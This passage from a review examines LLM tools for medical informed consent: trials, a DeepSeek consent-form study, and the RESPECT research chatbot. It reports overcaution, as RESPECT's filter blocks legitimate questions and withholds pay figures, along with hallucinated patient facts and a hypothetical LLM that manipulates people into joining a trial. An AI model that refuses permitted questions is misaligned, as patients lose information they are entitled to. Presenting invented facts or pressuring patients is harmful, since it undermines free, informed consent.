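| Knee replacement, ChatGPT | Anxiety five days after surgery | 8.3 | 10.7 |
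| CT scan, GPT-4o | How well informed patients felt, out of 10 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| CT scan, GPT-4o | Length of consultation | 120 seconds | 195 seconds |

In the vasectomy trial, men in the AI group talked with ChatGPT before their appointment. The apparently large difference in understanding is based on clinicians' impressions, and the review reports no test of what the men knew. A man who arrives with good questions may seem to understand more than he does. The clinicians may also have known who had used ChatGPT. Both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047 for understanding and 0.05 for time). The minutes saved don't include the time the men spent with the chatbot.

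Knee patients who used ChatGPT were less anxious, which has some value before major surgery, but consent does not require patients to be calm. They might be calmer because they understood the risks, or because the chatbot made the risks sound milder. Dababneh and colleagues cite a study of leaflets about pain medicines in which the AI versions had a more positive tone than the more serious originals. A hospital that used lower anxiety as its main measure of success could favor apps that play down the risks.

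A Turkish trial of coronary angiography, an X-ray test of the heart's arteries, comes closest to what consent requires. Patients who asked GPT-3 their questions understood the risks better than those who got the usual explanation from a doctor (p < 0.001), and the two groups were about equally satisfied. The review does not report the size of the difference in understanding.

In the CT study, 43 patients rated a chatbot before they saw the doctor, and another 43 rated the doctor's explanation alone. The chatbot answered from the hospital's approved information. Both groups felt about equally well informed, but those who had seen a doctor had fewer remaining worries (8.3 against 6.5, where a higher score means fewer worries). When asked separately how far the information had eased their worries, the groups showed no clear difference. Nobody tested what either group had understood, and in RELAY,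 readers' ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension.

The 75 seconds saved per patient would give a radiologist who sees 30 patients a day about 38 extra minutes. That is useful, but much less than Busch and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they cite an estimate of 11.4 minutes of counselling per patient, several times longer than the consultations they timed.

Older methods have better evidence. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension. So did all three methods in which a clinician tested patients and corrected their mistakes, or asked them to explain the information back. A hospital that wants patients to understand more could start with these methods, with or without an LLM.

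### Fuller consent forms with invented facts

An LLM can also write the consent document, which doctors often write hastily. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-written and doctor-written consent documents at a Beijing hospital. The study used the records of 70 patients whose rheumatic diseases were treated with targeted therapy, which can weaken the immune system. DeepSeek-V4-pro, a 2026 Chinese model, wrote the main content of a consent form for each patient. Three rheumatologists then scored these texts and the ones the patients' own doctors had written, without knowing which was which.

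| | DeepSeek's texts | Doctors' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Median quality score | 60 | 50 |
| Median score for alternative treatments | 5 | 1 |
| Texts with a hallucination | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Texts with another inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Texts with an omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |

Nearly all of the ten-point difference came from fuller coverage of benefits, risks and alternatives. The doctors' texts were especially poor on alternatives, which *Montgomery* requires British doctors to discuss. The difference in omissions could be due to chance.

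The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. The panel that designed the scoring scale also wrote DeepSeek's instructions, so the model had good guidance on what the scorers would look for. The doctors worked from a template with the same headings, but they wrote after talking with the patient and may have covered some alternatives in that conversation.

The hallucinations were mostly plausible guesses that DeepSeek presented as facts about the patient. Such errors are hard to spot because they fit the rest of the text. The three rheumatologists had the full case data, yet they gave both sets of texts a median of 4 for faithfulness to the record. Other doctors found the hallucinations by checking each statement against the record. A surgeon who only checks that an LLM's draft sounds sensible could therefore miss similar errors.

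The study did not measure patients' understanding. Patients had reviewed and signed their own doctors' forms as part of their care, but none saw DeepSeek's texts. DeepSeek's texts were slightly harder to read than the doctors' forms, and both required at least a senior secondary school reading level. Xie and colleagues recommend using LLMs to write first drafts and to check that a form covers everything, with a doctor verifying each item.

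### Keeping a person responsible

No single safeguard covers every condition for valid consent, so designers combine several.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of risks and alternatives | Disclosure | It may miss a risk that matters only to this patient |
| Answers from approved documents | Accurate disclosure | The LLM can still be wrong about the patient |
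| Questions that check understanding | Understanding | A patient may repeat an answer without seeing how it applies to her |
| A logged conversation | Evidence of what the patient heard and asked | The log may contain secrets, and the surgeon may not read it |
| A final talk with the clinician | Capacity, voluntariness and the final agreement | It may be too short or rushed |

Without a fixed list of points to cover, an LLM can leave out a great deal. In one study that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's answers to questions about spinal surgery covered only 48% of a standard consent form's content, though they added other useful details. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues suggest putting the LLM inside a larger program that shows every patient all the essential information at least once, which the LLM would then explain and expand on. To satisfy *Montgomery*, a consent app would also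 need to ask about the patient's work, hobbies and fears, and pass on anything that might make another risk material.

The Consent-GPT proposal mentions that LLMs could adjust risk estimates to a patient's age and other illnesses. Koliou and colleagues would leave the calculation to a prediction model validated for such patients, and let the LLM explain the result without changing it. That is safer, because an LLM can produce a convincing percentage that has no basis.

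*RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) describes a Stanford chatbot of the same name for people considering whether to join a research study. Its main safeguard is a set of approved questions and answers. The chatbot searches this set and gives the relevant entries to an LLM to write a reply. A filter first estimates whether the system should handle the question. The system should refuse, for example, to tell someone whether to take part.

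The researchers tested it with 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer, and compared it with GPT-4 working directly from the whole consent document.

| System | Rightly refused, of 100 | Rightly answered, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 97 | 25 |
| RESPECT without its filter | 94 | 31 |
| GPT-4 with the consent document | 90 | 36 |

The filter stopped three more bad questions but blocked about six more good ones. Designers can make the filter stricter or looser, and Giorgi and colleagues plot the results as a curve so that a hospital can choose its own balance. When the researchers reworded the 36 questions, GPT-4's replies were also closer to the approved answers than RESPECT's.

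Whether refusing too often is the safer mistake depends on what the app does after it refuses. If Jane asks about a risk and the app only says that it can't help, she loses information she may need, but if it also puts her question on a list for the surgeon, she only has to wait. RESPECT avoided giving exact figures for participants' pay even when asked directly, although a person deciding whether to join a study has a right to know them.

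Five research staff rated RESPECT's answers favourably, but nobody has tested it with people deciding whether to join a study. Giorgi and colleagues intend RESPECT to supplement the usual consent process for research, and a consent tool for surgery would need stricter testing.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson describe how a doctor and an LLM app could share the consent process in ordinary care. The doctor first discusses the patient's goals with her and introduces the app, which she can talk with for as long as she likes. The LLM then writes a report of her questions and concerns and flags anything she may not have understood. The doctor reads the report, discusses the flagged points with her and obtains her final consent.

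The report is the weak point because it relies on an LLM to detect what went wrong in its own conversation. If the app never mentioned pain, its summary may not list pain as a gap. A simple program could check the transcript against the fixed list. Before reading the summary, the surgeon could also ask the patient to explain the operation in her own words.

### Understanding is not the same as choosing freely

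Jane could answer every question about tubal ligation correctly and still be having the operation because her partner wants it. When she tells Consent-GPT that she doesn't want to upset him, it responds well, saying that the decision should be hers, that less permanent methods exist, and that she could talk to a counsellor. It also suggests a thorough discussion with her partner, which is reasonable advice for most couples but could be dangerous for a woman who is afraid of her partner.

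The app can't tell which situation Jane is in, or whether he is sitting beside her as she types. A doctor can ask him to leave the room. Using the app at home gives Jane more time but less privacy than a consulting room, and he could also read a transcript sent to her phone.

The pressure could also come from the app. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues give the example of a drug company that programs an LLM to nudge people into joining its trial. They propose that an LLM should be no more and no less persuasive than a person obtaining consent, but acknowledge that this is hard to measure. More people might enrol because the app pressured them, or because using it was easier than making an appointment. Testing participants' knowledge would not show which explanation was right, since a person can learn all the facts and still give in to pressure.

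A hospital could check for pressure more directly by comparing how often patients refuse or postpone an operation after using the app with how often they do so after talking with a person. It could also ask patients in private whether they had felt free to say no. The randomised results reported from the vasectomy, knee, angiography and CT studies include neither measure.

The clinician therefore has to do most of the checking for pressure in the final conversation, which these tools are meant to shorten. A surgeon who no longer has to list the risks could use the time to ask Jane in private whether she still wants the operation and what would happen if she cancelled it. If the hospital uses that time for another patient instead, the surgeon may only have time to check her signature.
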